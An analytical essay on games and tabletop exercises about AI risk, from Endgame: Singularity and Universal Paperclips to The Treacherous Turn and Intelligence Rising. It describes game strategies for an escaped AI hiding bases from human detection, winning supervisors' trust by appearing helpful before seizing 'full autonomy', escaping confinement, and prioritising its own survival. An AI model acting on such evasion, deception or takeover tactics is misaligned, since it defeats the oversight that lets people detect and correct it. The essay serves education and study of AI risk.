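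The rules therefore reward concentrating hardware in a few bases whenever suspicion is a bigger threat than losing hardware, which it usually is once the AI has a steady income. Money can replace a lost warehouse, but suspicion takes time to bring down. One player on the forum compromised by skipping the small warehouses, going straight to a large one, running a data centre as well, and holding several thousand in cash in case either was found. Two bases are enough to keep a single discovery from ending the game, and a third adds risk but little security.

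Larger bases also ease the conflict between growing and hiding. Late in the game, the player can grow by moving to bigger bases and faster processors, which provide more compute per discovery, so growth then helps the AI hide.

### Why suspicion gets out of hand

At the default setting in version 0.30b, a group that finds a base gains 10 percentage points of suspicion. Every midnight it loses a fixed share of whatever suspicion it has. The share differs between groups, so they can tolerate very different rates of discovery before they pass 100%:

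| Group | Suspicion lost per day | Rate of discovery that eventually loses the game |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 2% of its current level | One base about every 5 days |
| News media | 1.5% | One about every 7 days |
| Scientists | 1% | One about every 10 days |
| Covert agencies | 0.5% | One about every 3 weeks |

The last column follows from the other figures. If a group finds a base every *n* days, its suspicion settles into a cycle, rising 10 points with each discovery and falling 10 points before the next. For the covert agencies, the peak of this cycle reaches 100% when *n* is about 21.

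Players in 2007 had already found that the covert agencies were the most dangerous of the four groups. One player lowered the agencies' suspicion to 30% by keeping three stolen computers running idle at a time. Each computer had a 1% daily chance of being discovered by the public and a 0.75% chance of being discovered by the covert agencies, so the public usually found it first, and the public forgot sooner. The idle computers were in effect expendable decoys that kept the AI alive while the covert agencies' suspicion fell. A more ambitious solution in the thread is to leave Earth, where the covert agencies concentrate.

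In versions 0.28a and 0.30b, suspicion of 50% makes a base one and a half times as likely to be discovered, and suspicion of 100% doubles the chance. One struggling player described the chance as shooting up without limit once humans became aware of the AI. Version 0.25 may have been harsher, but the later rules are enough to produce much the same experience. Suspicion fades slowly and the player has several bases exposed at a time, so bases are discovered faster than the groups can forget earlier discoveries.

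Morkath complained that humans were finding a base every other day. On the 2010 figures, that is the highest rate a player can sustain. Four groups just below 100% suspicion would together lose 5 points a day, which is exactly what one discovery every two days adds, and the two balance only if the discoveries are spread across the groups in the most favorable proportions. A player losing bases this fast has to keep fewer of them. Building more warehouses to replace the lost ones, as players naturally would, brings defeat sooner.

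Going quiet works well if the player can manage it. One forum user made the scientists suspicious near the end of the game, destroyed everything except two time capsules, and waited until the suspicion had dropped to zero. Each capsule had a 0.1% daily chance of discovery, so it had a 69% chance of lasting a year. The player loses little except time by waiting, because the humans in the game keep no permanent record of what they found and no rival AI gets ahead in the meantime.

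Chance still matters. Nolan thought a guide to the hardest difficulty relied too heavily on average gains and losses, since a run of early discoveries can defeat a player who has made no mistakes. Nolan didn't consider a game safe until the AI had at least two time capsules, and perhaps not even then. Ideally, near-perfect play would win 90% of games on the second-hardest difficulty, Ultra Hard, and 10% on the hardest, Impossible. The AI's success rate therefore mostly reflects a designer's choice, as it does in the Civilization mod.

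### How players and reviewers took it

Several people in the 2007 thread lost early. One tried to keep a low profile but found that research was too slow while the chance of discovery was low, and that player's games ended within a few minutes. Morkath thought most people would give up if they couldn't get past day 200 without exploiting the protected opening.

Players who got further described making research discoveries every few weeks, then every few days, then every few hours. One player who had reached quantum computers considered the game as good as won, despite having lost ten lunar bases one after another. That player ended up with several quadrillion in cash, then realised that the world doesn't contain that much money. The developer replied that "money" was meant to cover other resources too, and admitted that the idea needed work.

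The same rules produce both the early losses and the late acceleration. Income depends on how much CPU the AI has, so it compounds from the first day, but for a long time the AI loses those gains when its bases are discovered. Once bigger bases and better technology bring the losses below the rate of growth, nothing else limits the AI, so the change can feel sudden.

The developers set the pace of the AI's growth partly by what was fun to play. The first test release of version 1.0, in December 2019, added new bases to smooth the way into the middle of the game, made processors at that stage better value, weakened the ones available near the end, and reduced the repetitive work needed to finish. Each change made sense as game design, but together they altered how quickly the AI takes off.

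The website Play This Thing reviewed version 0.27 of Endgame: Singularity in April 2008. The reviewer found the interface forbidding, but wrote that playing well became "chillingly like the hyperbolic expansion of computational resources that a hard take-off implies". A hard takeoff is a rise in AI capability so fast that people have little or no time to respond. The reviewer recommended the game as a way to get used to the shock of rapid change, which comes close to treating it as a lesson about AI.

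JayIsGames, another games website, reviewed it in July. Its reviewer compared it to the hacking game Uplink and to Pandemic 2, in which the player spreads a disease, and liked seeing things from the AI's side after so many games about fighting one. The reviewer also wanted to know whether humans would let the AI coexist with them in the end, which shows more sympathy for the escaped AI than alarm at what it might do. *Singularity*, a January 2010 blog post by CoderMan, goes further and recommends the game as a "cool fantasy" about taking over the world's computers to survive a hostile humanity. mordant23, who finished the game on Normal in 2012, was struck by how well it captured the theme of the singularity, but had come to it looking for a challenge with simple mechanics.

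The same rules left one reviewer thinking about a takeoff and another hoping the AI would be all right. Playing as the AI probably encourages the second response, because by the time its growth becomes frightening, the player has spent hours protecting it and has encountered humans only as a source of losses.

### Two later games

*rogue subroutine*, the homage by awarewolfgames, fits a similar story into about two hours. The AI again builds hidden bases, does research and increases its computing power. It hides by choosing good sites and waiting for suspicion to fade, but also by disrupting humanity's search, which awarewolfgames lists as one of the player's main activities. To grow, it still has to rebuild what the humans destroy. One player found this increasingly tedious and asked for a way to save a design and deploy it again.

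Heart of the Machine, which Arcen Games brought to version 1.0 in 2026, is a much larger commercial game. The AI lives in a single future city and acts through androids and other machines. An android can pass as ordinary equipment until it does something ordinary equipment wouldn't, so hiding depends on how the machines behave rather than on concealing buildings, as in Endgame: Singularity. To grow, the AI needs more bodies and structures as well as more computing power. It also has to decide how to treat the people around it. Endgame: Singularity mostly leaves out that decision, because it reduces people to four groups with a chance of finding the next base.

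## Universal Paperclips and games about running an AI lab

In Universal Paperclips, human supervisors give the AI more computing power because it makes the paperclips they want, and they continue until it no longer needs their help. The AI never has to hide, unlike the one in Endgame: Singularity, whose computers people destroy when they find them.

Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips* on 9 October 2017 as a free web page of plain text, numbers and buttons. The player takes the role of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. A year earlier, Lantz and three co-authors had considered what games a superintelligence might play with people. Their paper, *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius et al., 2016), reasons from the games that adults play with children and people play with animals. It concludes that games of domination, such as hunting, would put humanity at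 serious risk.

### From one paperclip to the whole universe

The player begins with one button. Each press turns an inch of wire into a paperclip, and selling paperclips pays for more wire. After 100 clips, the player can buy machines that make them automatically. Nothing on the screen yet suggests that the manager is an AI. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) compares this opening to Lemonade Stand, a 1979 game about running a child's drinks stall.

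At 2,000 clips, the game displays the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification". Trust is a score that the AI's supervisors raise as it makes more paperclips. According to Lifehacker, the player exchanges each point for either a processor or some memory. Processors produce "operations", which the player uses for research projects, and memory limits how many operations the AI can hold. The projects lead to better machines, catchier advertising and stock trading, which all help the AI make more paperclips and so gain more trust.

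Each extra processor adds more to the AI's creative speed than the one before. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017* reprints the part of the game's code that sets this speed at log₁₀(*p*) × *p*^1.1 + *p* − 1, where *p* is the number of processors. Ten processors give a speed of about 22 and a hundred give about 416, so the AI is about 19 times as fast with ten times as many processors.

Paperclips alone don't earn trust fast enough, so the player looks for other ways to please people. A cure for male baldness brings 20 points of trust and world peace brings 12. The AI can also cure cancer and stop global warming. These projects benefit people in the story, but the player buys them to get more processors. A supervisor who judged the AI by its results could not tell it from an AI that cared about people. Later, as Vice describes it, the player bribes the humans.

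The first stage ends with the HypnoDrones, which look like another marketing project and are described in the game as "Autonomous Aerial Brand Ambassadors". When the player releases them, the message log shows that all of Earth's resources are available for making paperclips, followed by "Full autonomy obtained". Schmalzer points out that the game leaves people's fate unclear, because the screen shows only information that helps make paperclips.

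Money disappears in the second stage, and the Universal Paperclips Wiki lists trust as now useless. In the code, new processors come instead from "swarm gifts", which the AI gets from its own machines. The player builds factories, solar farms, and drones that gather matter and turn it into wire. About 5.9 octillion grams of matter are available, close to the real mass of the Earth.

The player spends paperclips to get all this equipment. Leaving Earth takes five octillion of them, plus a large store of power. The AI gives up the paperclips it was built to make because doing so will bring in more later, and a player soon makes this trade without thinking about it.

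In the last stage, the player sends out probes that copy themselves and turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. The player, who received trust earlier in the game, now grants it to the probes, which work better with more of it. But some of the trusted probes undergo "value drift" and turn against the project. In one late-game display in 50 Years of Text Games, a player has launched 2,385 probes, which have produced 77.6 octillion descendants. Of these, 5.9 octillion, or nearly 8%, have drifted, and less than 0.01% of the universe has been explored. The AI now has the same problem its supervisors had, because it needs capable helpers but can't be sure they will keep wanting what it wants.

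Once the player has defeated the drifters and used up all matter except the AI's own equipment, the drifters' leader offers the AI exile in a new world, where the game starts again with a small bonus. A player who refuses takes apart the probes, factories and processors, then the memory, and makes the last hundred or so paperclips by clicking the original button. The final count is 30 septendecillion, or 3 followed by 55 zeros.

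This ending illustrates instrumental convergence more exactly than Endgame: Singularity does. The AI's goal gives it a reason to protect itself until its own parts are the only material left, and then a reason to destroy itself.

### How the player comes to share the goal

In an incremental game, a number rises with little effort, and the player can spend it to make it rise faster. Schmalzer's purest example is Number, a 2013 game that consists of almost nothing else. In 2010, the game scholar Ian Bogost mocked similar Facebook games with Cow Clicker, which let players click on a cow once every six hours. More than 50,000 people played it within a few months, and many pursued its pointless number in earnest.

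In an email to the news site GamesBeat, Lantz called AI safety "a perfect theme for a clicker game". GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* reports that he thought playing one gave people first-hand experience of being "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". He also hoped players would get a feel for exponential growth, which people find hard to grasp intuitively.

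In another interview, Lantz stressed that these players are intelligent. They know that paperclips don't matter, and still spend hours trying to make more. This is relevant to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is his reply to a common objection to his story, that an AI clever enough to take over the world would surely notice that its goal was silly. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes Universal Paperclips as a way to experience the thought experiment behind the thesis. A player who has stayed up late making paperclips may find the objection less convincing, because noticing that the goal was silly didn't make them stop.

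The display also lets players ignore human welfare without deciding to, because no number on the screen measures it. A player can push public demand for paperclips to 30,000%. Vice's critic wondered what kind of world needs so many, which the game doesn't explain.

The player's motives only partly match the machine's. New panels, currencies and rules keep appearing, and many people presumably continue because they want to see what comes next. A paperclip maximizer would keep going even if the game never changed. Players also set the goal aside when they close the browser. Lantz wanted them to be able to stop, so he gave the game a definite ending and left out the payments and social pressure that keep people playing Facebook games. Players feel a human being's brief absorption in a goal, although Yudkowsky praised the game for conveying what it is like to be something very far from human.

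### Control handed over

Growth puts the AI in danger in an escape game, but it makes the AI safer in the first stage of Universal Paperclips, where supervisors respond to rising output with more trust. The AI seems to conceal only the purpose of the drones, and it can wait until it has enough memory to release them.

The two games point to different weaknesses in oversight. Humans in Endgame: Singularity lose because they don't find enough of the AI's computers, so better detection would help them. The company in Universal Paperclips already knows where its AI is and what it produces. Its supervisors would need either a limit on the power they give the AI that good results alone could not raise, or a way to learn why the AI is being so helpful.

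A critic writing in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* felt less like the AI when playing Universal Paperclips than like an amateur researcher letting a boxed AI use some processing power. That fairly describes the supervisors' job. Lantz shows almost none of that job in the game, but other designers have built whole games around it.

### The shared risk counter in the Civilization mod

The Cambridge mod for Civilization V, which the developer Shai Shapira made and CSER released in January 2018, puts the player in charge of a country. The first country to collect enough AI research points wins the science victory, which in the standard game requires sending a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. Research buildings produce the points, and the chess computer Deep Blue is a wonder, a special building that speeds up the research.

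Every research building in the world also adds to a single counter called AI risk. In the version Rock Paper Shotgun reviewed in *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, everybody loses when the counter reaches 800. Military AI strengthens a country's army and adds much more risk. Safety labs slow the counter, but the technology for them arrives well after AI research. Players can also pay smaller city-states to build safety labs, according to The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod*, and can negotiate AI treaties with rivals.

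A simplified example shows why it matters that countries share the risk counter. Suppose each lab earns its owner one research point per turn and adds one point to the counter, and victory takes 150 research points. A country with five labs and no competitors wins after 30 turns, with the counter at 150. If six countries have five labs each, the counter rises by 30 a turn and passes 800 on turn 27, three turns before anyone can win. Doubling every country's labs brings the disaster forward to turn 14, one turn before the first possible victory. Only treaties or safety labs help, and a safety lab protects all six countries although only one pays for it. Avin told The Verge that investment in safety is "in some sense altruistic", and that the team had tried to reproduce this.

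Avin was surprised by how hard it became to manage the risk when a player's country lay between two aggressive neighbours, because wars used up the resources. But Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer, whose technology was far ahead of everyone else's, had no use for military AI and could wait for safety labs before building more research centres. The rules were the same, but the temptation to take risks depended on having a dangerous rival.

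Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer objected that the mod's players know exactly when disaster will strike, whereas much of the real danger comes from not knowing. Mike Cook, who created the game-designing AI Angelina, objected that disaster always comes unless players prevent it. Cook argued in a blog post, which MetaFilter users discussed in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), that Cambridge's name made this message seem academically endorsed. Avin knew that the mod might spread fear, but told MIT Technology Review that players also see the tools they have for reducing the risk.

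A random disaster would answer both complaints but create a new problem. If a rogue AI had a 1% chance of appearing each turn, players who ignored safety for 100 turns would still survive 37% of the time. Many survivors would conclude that safety research was a waste of money, and those who lost would blame bad luck. A fixed limit makes the lesson clear to everyone, but it presents a disputed danger as a certainty.

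### Three browser games

The recent browser games shrink the setting from a world of countries to one company. Going by the descriptions from Nick, *AI Lab* and galaxy.click, and the later updates to Project Basilisk, they share a basic structure:

| Game | What the player manages | What raises the risk | What lowers it | How the player loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice Before Us | A small lab and its resources | Building fast without alignment | Alignment work, AI of limited scope | A rival takes the lab's resources, or unsafe AI defeats everyone |
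| AI Lab | Compute, models and revenue | Every gain in ability | Alignment work | Revenue collapses, or rivals overtake the lab |
| Project Basilisk | Researchers, compute, data and money | Cutting safety work to save time | A separate line of alignment research | The company goes bankrupt, or a rival is first to AGI |

Nick made The Choice Before Us for a contest held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Entries had to explore or illustrate the main messages of the essay Keep The Future Human, which opposes the race to build human-level AI. The player can support or oppose a safety framework for the industry. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. The player is still under pressure, because by then the world depends on the lab's medicines and materials. The player wins by building "Tool AI", systems of limited scope that assist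 people without replacing them.

The essay recommends the same strategy, so the way to win was more or less settled before Nick designed any rules. A player can learn from the game what the essay proposes and why, but not whether real regulators would catch a cheating company as reliably as the game's regulators do.

Nick also wanted misaligned AI to feel real, so the game's buttons and text may start to misbehave as the AI becomes more powerful. One player enjoyed the small shock of realising that they had been unlocking the letters of AGI one at a time, as ordinary upgrades.

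AI Lab's maker, mmilovanovic87, is a professor of machine learning who wanted safety concepts to be "actual mechanics, not flavor text". The first of five planned phases takes about half an hour. It covers how models learn from data, including overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. Alignment decays over time, so the player has to keep paying for it. Rival labs and regulators are due in the second phase.

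In AI Lab, a company that neglects alignment loses its revenue, so even a selfish manager has a reason to be careful. Some real failures work this way, since customers leave a product that behaves badly. The harder case is a danger that doesn't hurt the company until it harms everyone, as in the Civilization mod. A player who has seen only the first kind might conclude that market pressure is enough to keep AI safe.

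Project Basilisk has the most detailed picture of alignment. Its designer conceived it as a sermon about the pressures on AI companies and wanted players to find the moral through their own actions. The player might skip safety work to save time, overlook where the training data came from, or ignore warning signs to keep investors happy. Version 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, added a second half about alignment. According to *all updates for Project Basilisk* (2026), the player balances four measures meant to keep the AI helpful, honest and harmless, deals with incidents and pauses in research, and decides how much autonomy to give the AI, up to complete freedom. The game's 15 endings depend on the AI's alignment and on how the player has run the company.

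### Why a careful developer hurries

Universal Paperclips explains why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would try to acquire processors, money and matter, but not why sensible supervisors would keep providing them. The lab games give a reason that doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or stupid.

In a simple example with invented figures, each of two labs is convinced that it is the more careful. Each puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it builds an AGI slowly, 15% if it hurries and 20% if its rival gets there first. If the rival is hurrying, a lab that goes slowly will lose the race and face the 20% risk, so hurrying looks safer. Both labs reason this way and hurry. The winner has then accepted a 15% risk by its own estimate. If both had slowed down equally, the same lab could have won with a 10% risk, and the loser's estimate would have been 20% either way.

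A player under pressure from a rival can arrive at this reasoning without seeing it written down. One player of Project Basilisk, a computer engineer who works with AI, commented on the game's itch.io page that they were excited to recognise their own job in it, but that by the end the recognition had become uncomfortable.

Games about running an AI lab mostly represent alignment as a score that falls when the player neglects it. The score doesn't explain the AI's behavior, so players who see a high number move on without learning, as they would from Universal Paperclips, why an AI might be most helpful just before it stops cooperating. The misbehaving buttons in The Choice Before Us are an attempt to address this by having the AI act on the player.

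The rival is also simpler than a real one. In Project Basilisk, its speed is a setting, and version 1.0 made competitors slower early in the game and faster later. A player can't negotiate with the rival or win its trust, as people playing rival labs in a group exercise can with each other.

### What the designers traded for fun

Avin's 2024 chapter lists the need to entertain among the weaknesses of fiction as a guide to AI's future, because what people enjoy may have little to do with what is likely. He says video games share this weakness and are also limited by their makers' skills and budgets, and his examples include the Civilization mod. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer similarly thought a hidden limit on the risk counter would be more realistic, but conceded that few people would enjoy a very long game that could end without warning.

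Lantz started from the story. He knew roughly where the game would end, tried to make each step towards it entertaining, and asked himself what writers such as Ted Chiang or Jorge Luis Borges would do. The game reached two million people, far more than the known audience of any other game here.

Project Basilisk's designer has given the fullest account of the trade-off between attracting players and giving them hard choices. Fewer than 1% of the people who started the first release finished it within a day, although it was meant to take about 80 minutes. The designer considered making the game impossible to lose and replacing the uncomfortable choices with ones that had no drawback. Both changes would probably have raised the player count, but the designer recognised the temptation the game was about, giving up what matters for a number that is easy to measure, and decided to keep the hard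 choices.

A tutorial worked better. People who went through it finished the game at four times the rate of those who didn't, though they may already have been more patient. According to galaxy.click, people have played the game 1,901 times for a total of 1,658 hours, an average of 52 minutes. Its 70 ratings there average 3.3 stars out of five. The designer noticed early on that people tended to either love or hate it, and one player on itch.io complained that incremental games are supposed to be relaxing.

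To keep beginners from losing repeatedly, the designer gives players whose company goes bankrupt bonuses when they start the next one. One fan advised others that bankruptcy is "a feature not a failure". Another player didn't know about the bonuses and never received them, because they kept restarting before going bankrupt. The bonuses penalize recklessness less than a game about irreversible mistakes should. Later versions let players choose a narrative mode without the bonuses, and version 1.0 reduced the reward for losing quickly.

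## Role-playing exercises run by a human referee

In a refereed exercise, players can offer a rival a treaty and then break it, which they can't do with the programmed company in Project Basilisk. But the referee rules on every move, so their beliefs about AI influence the results.

### Several players as one AI

The Treacherous Turn, in which the players jointly play one misaligned AI, grew out of a sketch by Daniel Kokotajlo. He imagined a game like Dungeons & Dragons in which the players secretly plan to take over the world and the referee plays everybody else, including the company that built them and the politicians in Washington. The character's abilities would be hacking and understanding people instead of strength and toughness.

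The hard part was getting ordinary people to play an AI that thinks faster and better than they do. For speed, Kokotajlo proposed letting the players stop the clock, so that they could argue about their next move for as long as they liked, or do a year's worth of research, while only an instant passed for the humans in the story. For better judgement, he proposed giving them a token with each self-improvement, which they could use to undo a move that had gone badly. In the story, the AI foresaw the trouble and never made the move. The token is clever, but it lets the players foresee the referee's ruling, so if the referee is wrong about how a security team would react, the AI's foresight is wrong in the same way.

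Other ideas made the game harder for the players. Some upgrades might create a new AI that didn't share the players' goals, giving them the same problem their makers had. If human overseers could read the AI's thoughts, a player who said certain words would raise the alarm, and the list of words would grow during the game.

Kokotajlo also sketched a variant of the strategy game StarCraft that requires no pretending. A player who builds a supercomputer brings a stronger human player into the match. The newcomer may share the builder's aims or may win only if everyone else loses, and only the newcomer knows which. Research centres make a loyal newcomer more likely. The builder can lend the newcomer troops and threaten to destroy the supercomputer if they misbehave, but a better player may find a way round the threat. The newcomer really is more skilled than the builder, but only by as much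 as one human can be better than another.

Kokotajlo hoped that a popular game of this kind would get many people to look for flaws in safety plans and would end the belief that someone could always shut the AI off. He also thought that watching machine-learning researchers and policy experts play would help predict what their real counterparts would do.

The takeover game became a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on AI safety. Kokotajlo mentored the team, iris holloway led the design and Aemilia Dixon managed the project. The team ran online test sessions of three or four hours each, and told outside groups that it might pay for recordings of their own sessions. It planned to release the game in late February 2023, and Kokotajlo announced it on 22 May.

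In The Treacherous Turn, the players share control of one AI. Each player typically controls one area of skill, called a theory, along with its upgrades and insights, according to the game's *Web Tool*. A plan that needs two kinds of skill therefore needs two players to agree on it.

Players have a budget of compute points to spend on computational actions. The game's online companion tracks the points, the actions under way and the turns that mark the passing of time. Groups use this tracker mostly in "long mode", which presumably covers longer stretches of the story. They also keep a log of their plans and mark the completed ones in green.

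The game master plays the people who might notice the AI, and the rulebook offers advice on portraying them. The companion's four tabs have no suspicion score like the one Endgame: Singularity keeps for each group of humans, so the game depends heavily on when the game master thinks a nurse or an engineer would start to worry.

In the starter scenario, A Game Called Reality, a game-playing AI is in an unfamiliar kind of game, where its score is the amount of happiness humans express. In the playtest version, the AI is in a nursing home. It has noticed what looks like an enormous game world outside, can't get into it, and goes looking for the internet. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads*, it begins at a stage called Confinement with skill in physical, agentic and epistemic theory (roughly, the material world, the behaviour of agents such as people, and knowledge). It has no digital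 theory, although many of the obstacles are digital, so a group that meets a locked computer may do better by trying to influence the staff.

The scoring rule shows how misalignment can arise without malice. The nursing home presumably wants its residents to be happy, but the AI's score depends only on the happiness they express. A resident who smiles out of politeness, or because the AI has told them a comforting lie, adds to the score just as a happy one does. Players who want a high score and realise that there are far more people outside the home can end up working against the staff.

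The scenario rewards risky and outlandish plans, and its setbacks are more instructive than punishing. This suits beginners, but it makes a group's success a poor guide to how easily a real AI would escape a real building.

One reader shared the release announcement with a local chat group, where it put somebody off. The reader had partly felt the same, because the wording reminded them of awful political art, until they started the rulebook. Kokotajlo agreed that political art is usually awful. He replied that the team had optimised the game almost entirely for fun, knowing that it would be useless otherwise, and that realism made it more fun. This answers the worry that the game would be a lecture. But optimising for fun also means that the game will seldom feature an AI that does nothing suspicious for two years, perhaps the most worrying kind, because it would be dull to play.

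The small team behind *The Treacherous Turn* made it open source. Kokotajlo encourages people to write scenarios based on their own expectations about how AI will be built and regulated, so groups with different expectations will face quite different human opponents.

### Two states, two companies and no AI

In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. No team plays the AI. The fullest account of the game is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, Futures, 2025), which covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

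In each turn, a team takes two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. The limit of two actions forces teams to prioritize. A president who uses one on re-election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI safety. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. A team can keep its policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then resolves them in private.

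Four numbers describe each team's strength: hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. A team can win by holding a large enough lead in one of them for a full turn, or by safely developing the most advanced AI in the game. The designers expect that AI to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams reach it through a technology tree with four levels and two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complicated environments.

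Suppose Alphabet has signed a pledge to finish all its safety research before going further, but secretly continues. In the same turn, China secretly tries to copy Alphabet's work. The facilitator weighs China's cyber power against Alphabet's, rolls dice, and tells the Chinese team what it got. Everyone else hears only what happened publicly. Alphabet may learn of the theft several turns later, when China announces a system much like Alphabet's.

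A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Often more than one team deploys such a system on the last turn, and each rolls separately. A single unsafe system means a bad outcome for everyone. If each roll had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of a good outcome would be 80% with one team deploying, 64% with two, and 51% with three.

### What happened in the 43 games

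When the companies did their research in public, they almost always ended up racing. They competed for talented researchers and put their effort into whatever would speed up later research. Companies close to the most advanced AI tended to either ignore safety until the end or try to get governments to pay for it. No team in any game delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

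Theft was just as common. Players stole the secrets behind rivals' AI or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. The victims often found out only near the end, after years of work in the story had benefited somebody else. Late in many games, one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so the side behind in AI had both a reason to steal and the means. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying first.

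Agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly were rare, and players often broke the ones they made. The facilitator made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort the players had put into verification, then asked each signatory in secret whether it was complying. Usually at least one team cheated. This can happen even when most players keep their word. If four parties sign and each has an independent 84% chance of complying, the chance that all four do is 0.84^4, or about 50%.

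Governments were slow to respond, and their players were often still working on misinformation or data protection while the companies automated large numbers of jobs. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, would fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly because of compute, and seized its chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

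The games that went well nearly always involved cooperation between states, and often a decision to pause while AGI was still some way off. This is compatible with the finding that no team ever delayed deployment, because that finding concerns teams that had already built AGI.

### Which patterns the players made

Some of these patterns come mostly from the people who wrote and refereed the game, and others from the people who played it.

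| Pattern | What the designers and facilitators decided | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early | Government teams mostly react to problems that have already appeared |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily | A US takeover has to pass extra checks that stand for Congress and the courts | The two Chinese teams plan together without being told to |
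| Agreements fail | The facilitator judges how easy cheating is | Each team chooses in secret whether to cheat |
| Nobody delays a finished system | The rules reward being first, and the facilitator offers a delay | Every team declines it |

The second row shows how easily a referee's ruling can be reported as a finding. The facilitators observed that nationalisation gave China an advantage in coordinating AI development, but they had themselves decided that nationalisation should be harder for the United States. That decision may well be realistic, but the support for it would come from American law and politics, and replaying the game wouldn't add to it.

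The refusal to delay is better evidence about people, because the players had a real choice and always made the same one. But it has an explanation that wouldn't apply to a real company. On the last turn, a team that waits gives up its only chance of winning, while a team that deploys an unsafe system risks only a bad ending to the game. A real chief executive would have to live with the consequences. One way to test this explanation would be to hide from the players which turn is the last.

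The project's six years of games can show how people behave once they believe they are in an AI race, and the results have been fairly consistent. The games can't confirm that such a race will happen, because the designers began by assuming one. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless presented them as validating the growing alarm about runaway competition in AI.

### Who refereed and who played

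Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher refereed all 43 games. They also helped design the game and wrote the article, a limitation they acknowledge. Their rulings sometimes differed, for example on nationalisation or on how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. Because they kept comparing notes, their agreement on a pattern is weaker evidence than agreement among three referees who hadn't conferred.

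After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what happened and rating eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. The forms cover 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, but otherwise the article relies on memory. To reduce the problems this caused, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't refereed any of the games, gave each facilitator only their own forms and had them list their conclusions separately before they met. That kept them from copying one another at the last stage, but it couldn't replace the missing records, and a dramatic betrayal is easier to remember three years later than a game spent quietly on regulation. This is probably why the article often uses phrases like "most games" and gives few counts.

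Most players came through word of mouth. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and all five conference games took place at Effective Altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. Such people ought to be more careful than the average executive, which makes it more striking that they never delayed. But players who already believe that AI companies are reckless may play a reckless one because the role seems to call for it. Their choices would then reflect what they think of AI companies and be weaker evidence of what they would do if they ran one.

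The problem is worse with foreign roles. Most of the players were European or American, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to one of the other. The players of the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as the American team did, and the facilitators write that they themselves have become more accepting over the years of China winning a race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They give other reasons too, above all that losing a race is better than a catastrophe. But to the extent that the games changed the facilitators' minds about China, they were responding mainly to Western players' ideas of how China would behave.

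By 2024, real AI progress had turned out close to the game's deliberately fast pace, which the referees had not expected. Their game was less accurate about who would lead. It has roles only for very large companies, but much of the most innovative work came from smaller ones such as OpenAI, which the game represents through its investor Microsoft.

All this describes one version of a game that keeps changing. The article leaves out games that used a set of policy options the team added in 2023, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. Comparing what players do in different versions would help separate their habits from the effects of the rules.

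### A seat for the AI

Other exercises add an AI player to the governments and companies. The best known comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that help build their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The group's tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people play organisations and a referee determines the results of their decisions. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, others can run the exercise themselves or have the group run it.

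In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. One played the US president, and another represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the scenario set how fast the AI's abilities grew, regardless of what the players did.

Dice rolls determined the goals of Adler's AI, which wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Using dice is a sensible way to represent that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the intended values. It also means the other players don't know in advance whether the AI is friendly. But as in Endgame: Singularity, survival was one of the AI's goals from the start, so its self-protection is no evidence for instrumental convergence.

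A participant in two of the group's exercises reported that the humans easily won the first, in which an unusually capable and worried American government led an international pause. The AIs easily won the second, in which China was the capable and worried government. The participant attributed this to China having little to bargain with, because America had more compute and influence. Even in the first exercise, China couldn't persuade a trading partner like Brazil to back its counterproposal to the American plan. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early in the second exercise. That scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, so there wasn't much time to try.

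The explanation is plausible, but with only one game of each kind, different players or a different roll for the AI's goals could also explain the result. Running each version ten times with the AI's goals held fixed would be a fairer comparison, but it would take more than 120 hours because each session lasts over six.

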